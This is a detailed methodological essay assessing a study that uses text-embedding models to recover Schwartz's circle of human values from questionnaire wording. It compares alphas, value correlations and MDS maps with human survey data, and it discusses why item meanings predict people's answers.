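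SQuID also gave a matrix that is nearly useless for factor analysis. The Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin measure, which indicates on a scale from 0 to 1 whether a matrix suits factor analysis, was 0.022, compared with 0.971 for the raw cosines. Yanitski and Westbury suggest that the subtraction removes the variation that all items share, which factor analysis depends on. A more direct reason is that the items add up to zero after the subtraction. The measure compares correlations with partial correlations, which are the correlations that remain between two items when all others are held constant. If 48 of the 50 items are held constant, the remaining two must add up to a constant, so when one rises the other falls by the same amount, and their partial correlation is −1. SQuID has this effect on any set of items. MDS does not use partial correlations, so the problem does not affect the map of values.

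The weakness with reversed items may do limited harm in Schwartz's questionnaire, because values on opposite sides of the circle usually differ in topic too. An embedding can separate controlling other people from protecting the environment by topic alone, without representing any conflict between them. Opposing values that share a topic are harder to separate. Self-direction–action and conformity–rules both concern whether a person does what others require, much as "I am the life of the party" and "I keep in the background" both concern behaviour in company.

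## How closely do the embedding dimensions match human survey data?

Pellert and colleagues check the nineteen values they extracted from text against Schwartz and Cieciuch's survey data. They compare how coherent the three items for each value are, how strongly each pair of values correlates, and where the values lie on an MDS map. According to their title, embeddings recover the values "on par with human data". This is accurate for the coherence of the items, but the coherence score means something different for embeddings than for people. On the maps, the best model does far better than chance but worse than nearly every human group.

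### Items that belong together

When the three items of a value have equal variances, Cronbach's alpha depends only on the mean correlation r̄ between them:

α = 3r̄ / (1 + 2r̄)

In survey data, r̄ is high when respondents who rate one item highly also rate the other two highly. If embedding coordinates replace respondents, r̄ is high when the three embeddings point in similar directions. Alpha then measures how close the three sentences are in meaning, relative to the average item.

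For Linq-Embed-Mistral, alpha averages 0.77 over the nineteen values, compared with 0.70 for people. The other four models average between 0.57 and 0.67. Alphas of 0.77 and 0.70 correspond to mean correlations of about 0.53 and 0.44 between items measuring the same value.

| Value | People | Linq-Embed-Mistral | Range of the other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 0.47 | 0.46 | −0.05 to 0.34 |
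| Face | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.18 to 0.51 |
| Achievement | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Security–societal | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.58 to 0.81 |
| Universalism–nature | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.66 to 0.86 |
| Mean of all nineteen | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.57 to 0.67 |

Humility has the lowest alpha among people and in all five models. Careless or confused respondents can't explain the models' low alphas, which must come from the sentences not being very close in meaning. Linq-Embed-Mistral's alpha falls furthest below the human alpha for Face. Respondents seem to find a common concern in the three Face items that is less obvious from the wording.

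Linq-Embed-Mistral has a higher alpha than people for 15 of the 19 values, but a higher alpha is not a better result here. In a survey, a low alpha is a sign that chance strongly influences people's scores. Embeddings contain no such chance variation. Three paraphrases of one sentence would have an alpha close to 1 but make a poor scale, because they would cover so little of the value. Even for human data, Schwartz and Cieciuch acknowledge that alpha has critics and offer it only as a rough guide.

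Values with high alphas in Linq-Embed-Mistral also tend to have high alphas in the human data. Across the nineteen values, the two sets of alphas correlate at about 0.81, or 0.70 without humility. Pellert and colleagues don't calculate this correlation, but it follows from the figures they publish. The wording of the items is therefore a good predictor of which scales will be coherent when people answer them. The human alphas vary between samples, though. In the Chinese sample of Wang and colleagues, alpha was 0.54 for face and 0.55 for benevolence–dependability, compared with 0.68 and 0.69 in the pooled data.

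The human alphas also come from uncentred ratings, unlike the embedding alphas. Without centring, anything that all items share raises alpha. In the raw Qwen3 embeddings that Yanitski and Westbury studied, items from different personality traits had a mean similarity of 0.57. Three items that similar would have an alpha of 0.80 despite measuring different traits. Centring the human ratings would probably lower their alphas too, so Linq-Embed-Mistral might then lead by more than 0.07.

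As a baseline, Pellert and colleagues gave each item 4,096 random numbers instead of an embedding and repeated this 10,000 times. Alpha averaged −0.05. The arithmetic of SQuID predicts almost exactly that, because subtracting the average of 57 items forces the mean correlation between them to −1/56:

α = 3 · (−1/56) / (1 − 2/56) = −3/54 ≈ −0.056

Random numbers are an easy baseline to beat, since any three sentences on related themes will resemble one another more than random lists of numbers do. A harder baseline would keep the real embeddings and randomly divide the 57 items into nineteen sets of three. The average alpha would again be near or below zero, but individual sets would vary much more, and some would contain three items on a similar theme, such as other people's welfare. An alpha of 0.91 would very likely stand out even among those sets, but humility's 0.46 might not.

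### The 171 pairs of values

Each of the 171 pairs of values has one correlation in the human table and one in the table from embeddings. For Linq-Embed-Mistral, these two sets of correlations correlate at 0.74 (interval 0.66 to 0.80), so a linear fit on the embedding correlations accounts for 55% of the variance in the human ones. This is the most direct test of value structure that Pellert and colleagues report, because it compares the complete tables without losing information by reducing them to a map.

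The result is strong for a model that has not learned from survey answers. It is well above the 0.49 that SQuID reached on Yanitski and Westbury's personality items, but that figure is for single items, and averaging several items usually cancels some quirks of wording. Hommel and Arslan trained on people's answers and obtained 0.59 for items and 0.84 for whole scales. The result here falls between those two figures, which is reasonable for averages of three items.

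Noise in the human data is unlikely to explain much of the other 45%, because with more than 50,000 respondents, random error in the pooled correlations is small. Most of the gap probably comes from pairs of values that people combine more readily or less readily than the wording suggests.

Pellert and colleagues also report no bias when they regress one set of correlations on the other. But it was almost impossible for one set to be higher than the other overall, because centring and SQuID give the two tables nearly the same mean correlation, and a fitted line always passes through the means of both variables.

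The interval of 0.66 to 0.80 is too narrow because the standard formula treats the 171 pairs as independent, when each value belongs to 18 of them. If an embedding model represents the three humility items poorly, for example, all 18 correlations involving humility will be off. In the personality data, where pairs also share items, the standard formula gives an interval of about 0.41 to 0.50 for a correlation of 0.456 over 1,225 pairs. Yanitski and Westbury resampled the items and obtained 0.34 to 0.58, which is more than twice as wide. Resampling the nineteen values would give a more realistic interval for the correlation of 0.74.

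A Mantel test, which shuffles the value labels, would also account for this dependence. A researcher would leave the human table as it is, randomly reassign the nineteen value names in the embedding table, and recompute the correlation. Each row and its matching column would be renamed together, so power might receive all of tradition's correlations. After several thousand shuffles, the share with a correlation of at least 0.74 estimates the probability of such a match arising by chance.

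The real labels would almost certainly do better than randomly shuffled ones, since 0.74 is a large correlation. A more useful test would shuffle labels only within each of the four higher-order groups, so that benevolence–caring could swap with universalism–nature but not with achievement. If the correlation hardly fell, most of the 0.74 would come from broad differences between the groups, such as care for others versus power, and little from the finer distinctions among Schwartz's nineteen values.

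### Aligning two maps

Pellert and colleagues align the two maps with Procrustes analysis before comparing them. The method centres both maps at the origin, then rotates or reflects one to minimise the sum of the squared distances between matching points. It may also enlarge or shrink that map, but it cannot move any single point relative to the others.

Four invented points show why this is necessary:

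| | Human map | Second map | Second map after a quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Power | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Security | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Universalism | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

The congruence coefficient is the cosine similarity between matching columns of coordinates, which for the horizontal coordinates x and y of the two maps is

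φ = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

Before the rotation, the horizontal coordinates are (0, 1, 0, −1) on one map and (1, 0, −1, 0) on the other. Their products add up to 0, so φ is 0 even though the maps have the same shape. After the rotation, φ is 1 on both axes. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* explains that, similarly, two groups with identical factor structures can have quite different factor loadings until a researcher rotates one solution towards the other.

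The table lists the congruence Pellert and colleagues found between each of the five models' maps and the pooled human map, along with each model's average alpha.

| Model | Congruence, horizontal axis | Congruence, vertical axis | Mean alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| gemini-embedding-exp-03-07 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| KaLM-embedding-multilingual-mini-instruct-v1.5 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
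| jina-embeddings-v3 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| mpnet-personality | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.57 |

Pellert and colleagues call the similarity of the Linq-Embed-Mistral map fair, citing a convention that defines fair similarity as 0.85 to 0.94, but the vertical axis reaches only 0.82. *From Affect to Values* applies the same range to value maps made from texts and from self-reports. *On Great Ape Personality Structure* is stricter and counts any coefficient below 0.85 as no similarity. This is too harsh for 0.82, which is very close to 0.85, but it does apply to most of the table, where every coefficient except the 0.88 is below 0.85.

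The jina and KaLM models have average alphas close to the human 0.70, yet their maps match the human map poorly. A model can therefore group three sentences about wealth together without placing wealth correctly in relation to tradition or tolerance, so a good alpha is only weak evidence that it reproduces Schwartz's circle of values. The mpnet-personality model also did poorly, even though it is the only one of the five trained on people's questionnaire answers. Those answers were about personality, and the training seems not to have carried over to values.

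On the aligned Linq-Embed-Mistral map, power–resources, conformity–interpersonal and universalism–tolerance lie almost exactly where they do on the human map. The two security values also overlap strongly with their human counterparts, and self-direction–thought and power–dominance come close. The three universalism values form a cluster roughly opposite the two power values, as Schwartz's theory requires. Stimulation is the clearest mismatch, because it lies much closer to hedonism than it does on the human map. The theory allows this, since it places the two values next to each other but doesn't fix the distance between them. A principal component analysis, another way of reducing the data to two dimensions, produced similar clusters but a less circular arrangement.

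### Testing the order of the circle

Procrustes alignment always finds the best available match, so even unrelated maps look somewhat alike after alignment. For a significance test, Pellert and colleagues aligned pairs of 1,000 random vectors, repeated this 1,000 times and never reached the congruence of the real maps. The test is hard to interpret because chance agreement depends on the number of points. If someone shuffles the names of nineteen values spaced evenly around a circle, the mean congruence over the two axes after the best rotation or reflection will average about 0.27 and exceed 0.45 roughly once in twenty shuffles. With 1,000 points, the average would be only about 0.04.

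Linq-Embed-Mistral's mean of 0.85 is far higher than anything shuffling the values would produce. The mean for mpnet-personality is 0.40, which is low enough that its map can't be distinguished from a circle with the values in random order.

In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) used a shuffled circle as a control in a different task. They had a classifier label sentences with the Schwartz values they express, and tried to improve its labels by using the circle in two ways. The first penalised the classifier during training for giving probability to values far around the circle from the correct one. The second left the trained classifier unchanged but adjusted its choice of labels, favouring neighbouring values and discouraging pairs at least eight steps apart. As the control, they repeated both with the nineteen values in random order around the circle.

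Training with the true circle lowered the classifier's average error, measured in distance around the circle, from 0.134 to 0.131, but training with a random circle as a control lowered it to 0.127. Without the control, the small improvement would have looked like support for Schwartz's order. When Yeste and Rosso adjusted the labels after training, only the true order reduced their measure of incoherent labelling, from 0.563 to 0.548, while the random order left it at 0.563. The true order had an advantage there because the measure relies on distances around Schwartz's circle. The accuracy of the labels did not change noticeably.

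A full shuffle is too easy a test for the best embedding model, and shuffling values only within their higher-order groups would be more informative. If humility, face and hedonism stay in place on the evenly spaced circle and the other values are shuffled within their four groups, the expected congruence is about 0.87. This is the average cosine of the angle between each value's old and new positions. A map that places the four groups correctly but orders the values within them at random would therefore agree with the human map about as well as Linq-Embed-Mistral does.

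The coefficients of 0.88 and 0.82 are therefore good evidence for the broad layout of the circle but cannot establish the finer order. The near-perfect placement of several single values suggests that the map contains some finer information. Pellert and colleagues judge the map's agreement with the theory by eye, but they could easily add a count of the values that are out of order.

Congruence coefficients from different studies also require careful interpretation. *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives* reports an overall congruence of 0.84 between the theory and a map of values scored from people's life stories, and interprets this as quite high replicability. But the map's individual axes had a congruence of only 0.71 and 0.35 with the theory, and power lay close to benevolence, its opposite in the theory. The overall figure probably compares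 distances between points, which are never negative, so even rather different maps score high.

### One model out of five

The main results all come from Linq-Embed-Mistral, which Pellert and colleagues chose because it agreed best with the human data. Choosing the best of several models and reporting its score on the same data tends to exaggerate how well it would do elsewhere. Luck alone probably does not explain its lead, since its horizontal congruence is 0.16 higher than the next model's. But the finding is about one model, and a researcher who had picked one of the other four would have reached a much less favourable conclusion about embeddings.

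Pellert and colleagues argue that the MTEB ranking is a good guide to which model will work, and they expect higher-ranked models to do better still. The ranking's best open and best closed models did come first and second on the maps. But there were only five models, and they differed in size, training and use of a prompt all at once. It would be cleaner to choose the model in advance, by its MTEB rank or its agreement with people's answers to another questionnaire, and then run it on the PVQ-RR once.

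The three personality questionnaires could have provided an outside check. Pellert and colleagues cite them in the abstract of the published version as a sign that SQuID applies beyond values, but they did not compare the wider range of correlations with people's answers, so the result does not show how well embeddings match human data. The closest to an outside check is Yanitski and Westbury's study, which used a newer embedding model and found only a small gain from SQuID.

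No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison on the PVQ-RR yet, with the same models or newer ones. Repeating it would take little work, because Pellert and colleagues have published their code and the embeddings take minutes to compute. A version with newly written items would be especially useful, since the models' training data may have included the original questionnaire.

Other languages are also untested. Pellert and colleagues leave them to future work and suggest comparing a model's map with the maps of individual countries to find out which cultures it resembles. Schwartz and Cieciuch have made versions of the questionnaires available in 47 languages. But the differences between countries are mostly small, and a model that agrees with the pooled map at about 0.85 differs from it more than most countries do. A slightly closer match with one country than with another could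 therefore easily be due to the model's own errors.

### Human maps as a yardstick

"On par with human data" could mean that a map from embeddings agrees with the pooled human map as well as a new sample of people would. Schwartz and Cieciuch's test of their 49 groups provides figures for this comparison. Every group scored above 0.90 on the first dimension, so a group with 0.88 would have come last. On the second dimension, at most three groups can have scored below 0.82.

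The two studies may orient their axes differently, which affects how much agreement each axis shows. It is therefore safer to compare the mean agreement over both axes, which is about 0.95 for the average human group and 0.85 for Linq-Embed-Mistral.

A survey sample doesn't need many people to score higher than the best model. The six smallest samples in Schwartz and Cieciuch's data, with between 226 and 249 people each, all exceeded 0.90 on both dimensions. Results can be much worse with fewer respondents. Wang and colleagues aligned the maps of several age groups with the map of their whole Chinese sample. Congruence on the two dimensions was 0.78 and 0.48 for the 91 people aged 51 to 60, compared with 0.85 and 0.92 for the 577 people aged 31 to 40. Wang and colleagues give the small sample and the history this generation lived through as possible reasons for the oldest group's result.

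Maps made from human survey data also depart from the theory. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* reports that only 12 of the 19 values followed the predicted order in its sample, even though the MDS program started with the values arranged in the theoretical circle. Hedonism and stimulation swapped places, and the two benevolence values were not in their predicted positions. A few misplaced values would therefore not distinguish a map made from embeddings from every human one.

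However, such departures have different causes in survey data and in embeddings. *Structural equivalence of the values domain across cultures* (2008) examined students and teachers from 38 countries, using Schwartz's older questionnaire, and found that chance differences in who took part caused some, but not all, of the deviations from the average structure. Researchers can reduce that part by recruiting more people. The embeddings of 57 fixed sentences involve no sampling of respondents, so repeating the analysis gives the same disagreement with the human map. Only a different model, different items or a different way of processing the embeddings could reduce it.

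## Why do the meanings of items predict how people answer them?

The embeddings of the best model account for 55% of the variance in the correlations between values in the human survey data. The model's only input was the wording of the items, so the wording must be related to how people answer. There are four plausible explanations. People may rate two items alike because the items mean similar things. Schwartz and his colleagues may have written the theory's structure into the items. Language may reflect which motives tend to occur together in people. Or the model may have memorised the questionnaire or the theory from its training text.

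More than one of these explanations can be true. If language records how motives combine, embeddings contain information about people, but if the model memorised Schwartz's theory, the embeddings only reproduce what he had already published. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires about leadership, personality and mental health.

### Five sources of a correlation

Ratings of two items can correlate for reasons that have nothing to do with language. *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* (Leising, Borgstede and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five mechanisms that can produce correlations between ratings. The table gives an example of each, and the last column adds how far an embedding could reflect it.

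| Source of the correlation | Example | Could an embedding reflect it? |
|---|---|---|
| A common cause | A brain injury causes both headache and dizziness | Only if people often write about the two together |
| One characteristic affects another | Someone who gets into fights loses jobs | Only if people often write about the two together |
| Shared meaning | "Punctual" and "reliable" both depend on how late someone arrives | Yes |
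| The rater's attitude | Someone who likes a person calls them joyful and not jealous | Partly, because some words are more flattering than others |
| Response style | Some raters agree with almost any statement | No |

In this model, the correlation a single mechanism produces is the product of the strengths of its links. Shared meaning has two links, from the person's lateness to each of the two judgments. A common cause has four, because it affects two characteristics, each of which affects a judgment. Two links of 0.64 and four links of 0.8 both give a correlation of 0.41, so we can't tell from the size of a correlation which mechanism produced it.

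### Answers that follow from meaning

The semantic theory of survey response holds that the meanings of items largely determine how the answers to them correlate. Someone who agrees that today is Monday will also agree that tomorrow is Tuesday, and we don't need a hidden trait to explain why. In *Predicting Survey Responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) argue that many survey items are linked in the same way, only less obviously. For example, employees who say they like their workplace will probably also say they do not want to quit.

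Arnulf and colleagues tested the theory with two older ways of measuring similarity in meaning. Latent semantic analysis represents words by the texts in which they occur, in this case newspaper articles, business magazines and press releases. The second method uses WordNet, a database of word meanings that linguists compiled by hand. For every pair of items in a survey, they computed similarity scores from the text and used them in a regression to predict the correlation between people's answers.

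| Questionnaire | Respondents | Variance in item correlations that wording explains |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 1,649 people at a financial company | 79% |
| Leadership, motivation and work outcomes | 255 people at a research agency | 53% |
| Several leadership theories, job attitudes and work outcomes | 981 people in the Norwegian armed forces | 47% |
| Five-factor personality inventory | 5,332 business students | 0.4% |

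The 79% for the leadership survey depends partly on leadership theory. Neither text method handles negation well, so both rate "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as very similar. But 264 of the survey's 990 pairs of items correlated negatively, and nearly all of these paired an item about passive management with another item. Arnulf and colleagues gave such pairs a minus sign in advance because the theory expects them to conflict. This correctly identified 255 of the 264. The result for values doesn't depend on theory in this way, since SQuID takes no signs from Schwartz's theory.

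Respondents in the leadership survey were rating their own supervisors, which allows another explanation. An employee who likes a supervisor may call them both inspiring and effective without inferring one from the other. Flattering items would then correlate positively with each other and negatively with unflattering ones. The similarity scores, with their added signs, predict much the same pattern, so it is hard to tell whether the correlations come from the items' meanings or from employees' attitudes toward their supervisors.

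When Arnulf and colleagues also added information about which scales the items came from to the regression, the explained variance rose to between 68% and 87% in the three workplace surveys. The predicted average correlations between scales then equalled the observed ones exactly, but a regression that fits a separate constant to each pair of scales reproduces those averages whatever the items mean.

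The theory failed on the personality inventory. Arnulf and colleagues had expected this, because test developers sometimes deliberately avoid near-synonymous items in personality tests. Newer text methods do better. Yanitski and Westbury found a correlation of 0.46 between item similarity and answers on another five-factor inventory, which corresponds to 21% of the variance. The earlier failure was therefore probably due in part to methods that represent single words rather than whole sentences. But 21% is still well below the figures for workplace surveys, so how closely answers follow meaning seems to depend on the questionnaire.

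*Measuring the menu, not the food* (Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon, 2024) presents the strongest version of this theory. It reviews a decade of studies and concludes that much psychological research has measured how people represent concepts (the menu) and not the things the concepts stand for (the food). According to the paper, text algorithms can predict 80 to 90% of the patterns in people's answers. That is the top of the range, since wording alone explained only about half of the variance in two of the three workplace surveys from 2014.

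*Culture Blind Leadership Research* states explicitly that the theory predicts the relations between items, not how high people score on them. This is true even of the theory's strong form. From the meanings of the items, one might work out that a person who cares about obeying rules probably also cares about not upsetting others, but not how much that person cares about either.

### The dispute over trait ratings

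Psychologists debated a similar question decades earlier. The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade claimed that correlations among personality ratings reflect the similarity of words more than the behaviour of the people described. *Personality Traits* (Romer and Revelle, 1984) rejects this claim but summarises the evidence for it. In seven studies, Shweder and D'Andrade compared correlations from records that observers made while watching people, correlations from ratings that the observers gave later from memory, and the similarity in meaning of the words. The pattern in the later ratings correlated with word similarity at 0.75 on average. The pattern in the records correlated at only 0.26 with word similarity and about 0.25 with the later ratings.

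In 1931, Theodore Newcomb published data on 30 boys at a summer camp. Loudly expressing delight or disapproval correlated with talking a lot at the table at 0.08 in records made at the time, but at 0.92 in later ratings of the same boys. Shweder concluded that the average person "confuses propositions about likeness with propositions about co-occurrence likelihood".

Romer and Revelle blame the way observers recorded behaviour. Observers usually had to file each act under a single category, so an act that they recorded as dominant could not also count as extraverted, although the two words overlap in meaning. If observers use eight categories equally often, any two of them correlate at −1/7 in such records, whatever the categories mean. (The same arithmetic gives the embeddings their small negative mean correlation after SQuID.)

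To demonstrate the effect, Romer and Revelle ran an experiment with eight psychology graduate students. The students read 32 sentences about eight invented men, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". While reading, four students chose which of eight traits best described each sentence, and the other four rated every sentence on all eight traits. All the students then rated the men on the same traits from memory.

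| Average match between | One trait per sentence | All eight traits rated |
|---|---|---|
| Word similarity and immediate judgments | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Word similarity and ratings from memory | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Immediate judgments and ratings from memory | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The students who chose a single trait reproduced the pattern that Shweder and D'Andrade had found. For the other students, memory introduced no extra similarity. If word meanings influence only the immediate judgments and memory then preserves these, the correlation between word similarity and the ratings from memory should be 0.71 × 0.91, or 0.65, close to the observed 0.63.

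This is a good reply to the charge that memory distorts ratings, but it doesn't show that traits go together in behaviour. The students read sentences built from trait words instead of observing behaviour, and Romer and Revelle had designed the men described to be consistent. The experiment also supports part of the original claim, because meaning influenced the judgments as soon as the students made them. Romer and Revelle accept this and consider it harmless, since anyone who uses the words correctly will also judge a domineering person to be assertive.

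In another reply, *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, Semin and Greenslade proposed that conceptual similarity affects ratings on trait adjectives but not ratings on verbs for particular behaviours. Value items describe what matters to someone in general, so they are closer to trait adjectives, and conceptual similarity would affect their ratings too.

The dispute matters for values because answers to the PVQ-RR are ratings too. Trait ratings matched word similarity at 0.75, about as closely as the human correlations for values matched the embedding correlations (0.74). The studies differ too much to compare the figures exactly, but agreement of this size does not require a language model. Neither figure shows whether people who seek excitement take less care of their safety. To find out, researchers would need records of what people do, in which one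 action could count towards several values.

### Items written to express a theory

Yanitski and Westbury describe questionnaire items as a proposal, in ordinary language, about what a construct contains. Researchers write items to cover the construct, then keep the ones that work best when people answer them. Both steps put structure into the text. For the PVQ-RR, researchers wrote sentences for nineteen definitions and revised the questionnaire over several rounds of data, so the sentences that the models later embedded were chosen partly on the basis of people's earlier answers.

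Selecting items can make the structure of a questionnaire's text much clearer. Yanitski and Westbury narrowed their 50 personality items to five per trait, keeping the items whose embeddings were closest to those of the trait's other items. They compared the clusters in the embeddings with the five traits, using a measure that is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. The score rose from 0.53 for the full questionnaire to 0.81 for the shortened one, and none of 200 random selections of the same size scored above 0.79. Psychologists who discard poorly fitting items may have a similar effect without using embeddings.

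The meanings of items can reveal how they group before anyone has answered them. Yanitski and Westbury describe a study by Garrido and colleagues (2025) of items that the language model GPT-4o wrote for six facets of personality. A network method found the right number of groups in 43.4% of 500 sets of items, and almost always once the researchers had removed redundant and unstable items. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Semantic Structures in Psychological Scales*, clustered items from published questionnaires on negative emotions, personality and well-being without fixing the number of clusters. The groups often resembled the intended constructs, although the method requires researchers to reword reverse-keyed items positively first.

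All these results are about which items belong together, and the explanation works best for that question with values too. An author who writes three sentences about wealth will almost certainly make them resemble each other, and items for neighbouring values may share vocabulary because the values' definitions overlap. But nothing in the task requires the author to make the sentences about wealth opposite to those about tolerance. Researchers could test how much the authors' knowledge of the theory matters by asking people who have never heard of the circle to write items for one value each. If the embeddings of those items still formed the circle, knowledge of the theory could not be the reason.

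Writing a theory into a questionnaire also doesn't make people answer the way the theory predicts. If their answers fit the theory, either they are following the meanings of the items or the theory is right about people. So how the questionnaire was written can't explain the fit on its own.

### Language as a record of how motives combine

Embedding models learn from the contexts words appear in, which reflect facts as well as definitions. Yanitski and Westbury cite work by Grand and colleagues (2022), who drew lines through a word embedding space between opposites such as "small" and "large". The order of everyday words along these lines matched people's ratings for many features, but not all. A model might learn about motives in the same way. If texts about adventurous people often mention parties and seldom mention insurance, stimulation will end up closer to hedonism than to security.

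This is hard to distinguish from shared meaning, as an example from Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon shows. They used latent semantic analysis to compare four sentences about a garden. "The lawn is wet" had a similarity of 0.80 with "It is raining" and only 0.44 with "The sun is shining". They present this as a case where meaning alone predicts what people would report. But rain and a wet lawn are linked by cause rather than meaning, and the algorithm learned this fact about the world from the way people write.

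The same example shows why such a record is unreliable. "It is raining" and "It is snowing" had the highest similarity, 0.93. They share a topic but are seldom true at the same time. Hedonism and stimulation could likewise be close in an embedding because people who want one tend to want the other, or merely because both are about enjoyment.

Human judges could help separate these possibilities. For each of the 171 pairs of values, one group could judge how similar the two are in meaning, and another could judge how easily a single action serves both. If embeddings contain information about compatibility, they should match the compatibility judgments even among pairs judged equally similar in meaning. Shweder's objection would still apply, since people may judge compatibility by likeness. A stronger test would therefore look at choices, for example whether people who accept a risky but exciting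 job also tend to give up insurance.

### Did the model memorise the questionnaire?

The PVQ-RR is openly available online, so it may have been in the models' training data. Pellert and colleagues acknowledge this but do not consider it a crucial problem. They gave the models no information about their aim to reconstruct the values, and used either the survey's own instructions as a prompt or no prompt. They add that Linq-Embed-Mistral is only moderately large and does well on a wide range of other tasks.

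Withholding the aim from the model doesn't rule out that seeing the questionnaire in training affected the results. If the training text included pages that list the three hedonism items under the heading "Hedonism", training could have moved their embeddings closer together, and they would remain close whatever the prompt. The prompt also came from the questionnaire, so it could even have triggered associations learned from such pages. A model with 7 billion parameters has ample room to store 57 short sentences. Its results on other tasks suggest that it can represent unfamiliar sentences, but they are not evidence that the questionnaire items were missing from its training text.

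Two findings give better reasons to doubt that memorisation is the main explanation. A model that had learned the scoring key should place the three humility items close together, but humility has the lowest alpha in all five models, as it does among people. The 50 personality items are also public, and Yanitski and Westbury say they cannot rule out that their model learned the traits from published lists. Yet six of those items were closer to another trait's average item than to their own trait's average item.

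If stored lists were responsible, larger models should also do better, because they can store more. For the personality items, Yanitski and Westbury found that the correlation between two items belonging to the same trait and their similarity was 0.40, 0.46 and 0.42 for models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, so it did not rise steadily with model size. On a questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress, however, the clusters matched the intended scales better with each larger model. A better representation of the sentences' meaning could explain this improvement just as well as memory could.

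The method used on the leadership survey, latent semantic analysis, could hardly have memorised anything. It learned from newspapers and press releases, and it built up the meaning of each item from separate words. Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon also point out that the respondents answered in Norwegian, while the algorithm worked on the English text. Wording can therefore predict answers without memorisation, at least in that survey and with some help from theory in determining the signs.

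To test directly whether memorisation explains the match for values, researchers could write new portraits for the nineteen values after the model's training had ended and keep them off the internet. A new sample of people would then answer both the old and the new items. If the embeddings matched people's answers equally well for both, memorisation of the original items could not explain the match. If the match were weaker for the new items while people's answers to them still formed the circle, memorisation would explain part of the original match. A model might still use words such as "tradition" or "power" in the new items to arrange the values as textbooks do, so some of these items should describe concrete choices and avoid the theory's vocabulary.

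Hommel and Arslan have done something similar for other questionnaires. Their model's accuracy was 0.71 for items and 0.89 for scales in a pilot study, and it fell to 0.59 and 0.84 in the preregistered study with novel items. Most of the accuracy remained, so familiarity with particular items from the survey training cannot explain it. But items new to that training may already have been published, and the underlying language model may have been trained on them elsewhere. Garrido and colleagues used newly written items, but their result concerned how the items group, not how people answer them.

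### Where meaning and answers part

If answers depended only on the meaning of the items, a good measure of how similar two items are in meaning would predict the correlation between their answers almost perfectly in a large enough sample. Predictions so far fall well short of that, even those from models that have learned from people's answers.

| Study | What it compares | Model trained on people's answers? | Correlation with human data | Variance explained |
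|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yanitski and Westbury | Personality items | No | 0.46 | 21% |
| Hommel and Arslan | Items on various topics | Yes | 0.59 | 35% |
| Feraco and Toffalini | Items on character strengths | Yes | 0.67 | 45% |
| Pellert and colleagues | Averages of three value items | No | 0.74 | 55% |
| Hommel and Arslan | Whole scales on various topics | Yes | 0.84 | 71% |

Feraco and Toffalini (2025), whose work Yanitski and Westbury summarise, compared the wording of a character-strengths questionnaire with the answers of 31,697 people. According to Pellert and colleagues, Feraco and Toffalini built their method on mpnet-personality, the model already trained on questionnaire answers. They tested various ways of grouping the items into factors. Every grouping that fitted the similarities in the text also fitted the answers, as did about half of the groupings that did not fit the text.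 Groupings found in the wording thus tend to hold in people's answers, but the answers also support groupings that the wording does not show.

A Japanese study of 145 psychiatric symptoms suggests why embeddings and people's answers sometimes differ. Kojima and colleagues (2026), whom Yanitski and Westbury also discuss, ran factor analyses on the embeddings and the answers. A general factor covering all the symptoms was nearly the same in both, with a congruence of 0.97, but the narrower factors differed. Insomnia and physical symptoms formed one factor in the answers but not in the embeddings. People who sleep badly often have physical complaints as well, perhaps for bodily reasons, but the descriptions of the two have little in common, so the embeddings don't reflect the connection.

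The close match on the general factor offers little reassurance about values, because within-person centring and SQuID both remove most of what all the items have in common before anyone compares the two tables. The agreement on values therefore has to come from the finer distinctions among items, where the psychiatric data diverged.

In the Big Five data, the embeddings partly mixed extraversion with agreeableness, which people's answers kept separate. Yanitski and Westbury extracted five factors from the embeddings and compared them with five factors from the answers of 874,434 people. The best congruence for each trait was 0.92 for openness, 0.84 for conscientiousness, 0.80 for neuroticism, 0.64 for extraversion and 0.52 for agreeableness. The embedding factor for extraversion matched people's agreeableness factor just as well as the embedding factor for agreeableness did, also at 0.52.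 One likely reason is that English describes sociable people and warm people in overlapping words. In people's answers, every item was most strongly related to the factor of its own trait.

The embeddings also reflected agreement between items much better than conflict, since opposed items were about as similar as unrelated ones. A curve that allows for this accounts for 40% of the variance in the similarities (without SQuID), compared with 21% for a straight line.

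### The 45% that remains for values

Pellert and colleagues suggest that the unexplained 45% could come from differences between what ratings and embeddings measure, noise in people's answers, or biases in the text that models learn from. Random noise is unlikely to matter much because the human sample is large, and results from the other questionnaires suggest more specific reasons.

Some of the gap is probably due to quirks in the wording of single items. Hommel and Arslan found that explained variance rose from 35% for items to 71% for whole scales, and with only three items per value, one unusual word can still affect the average. Researchers could embed ten or twenty new sentences for each value and compare the averages with the existing table of human data, without collecting new answers. This is unlikely to close the gap completely, because even for whole scales, and with training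 on people's answers, Hommel and Arslan's model left 29% of the variance unexplained.

Shared causes may account for another part. People may hold two values together because of their circumstances, much as insomnia and physical symptoms can occur together. For example, a religious upbringing might strengthen both tradition and benevolence, even though their items describe quite different things. The two values would then correlate more strongly in people's answers than in the embeddings. Comparing people with similar backgrounds would show whether the correlation in their answers shrinks.

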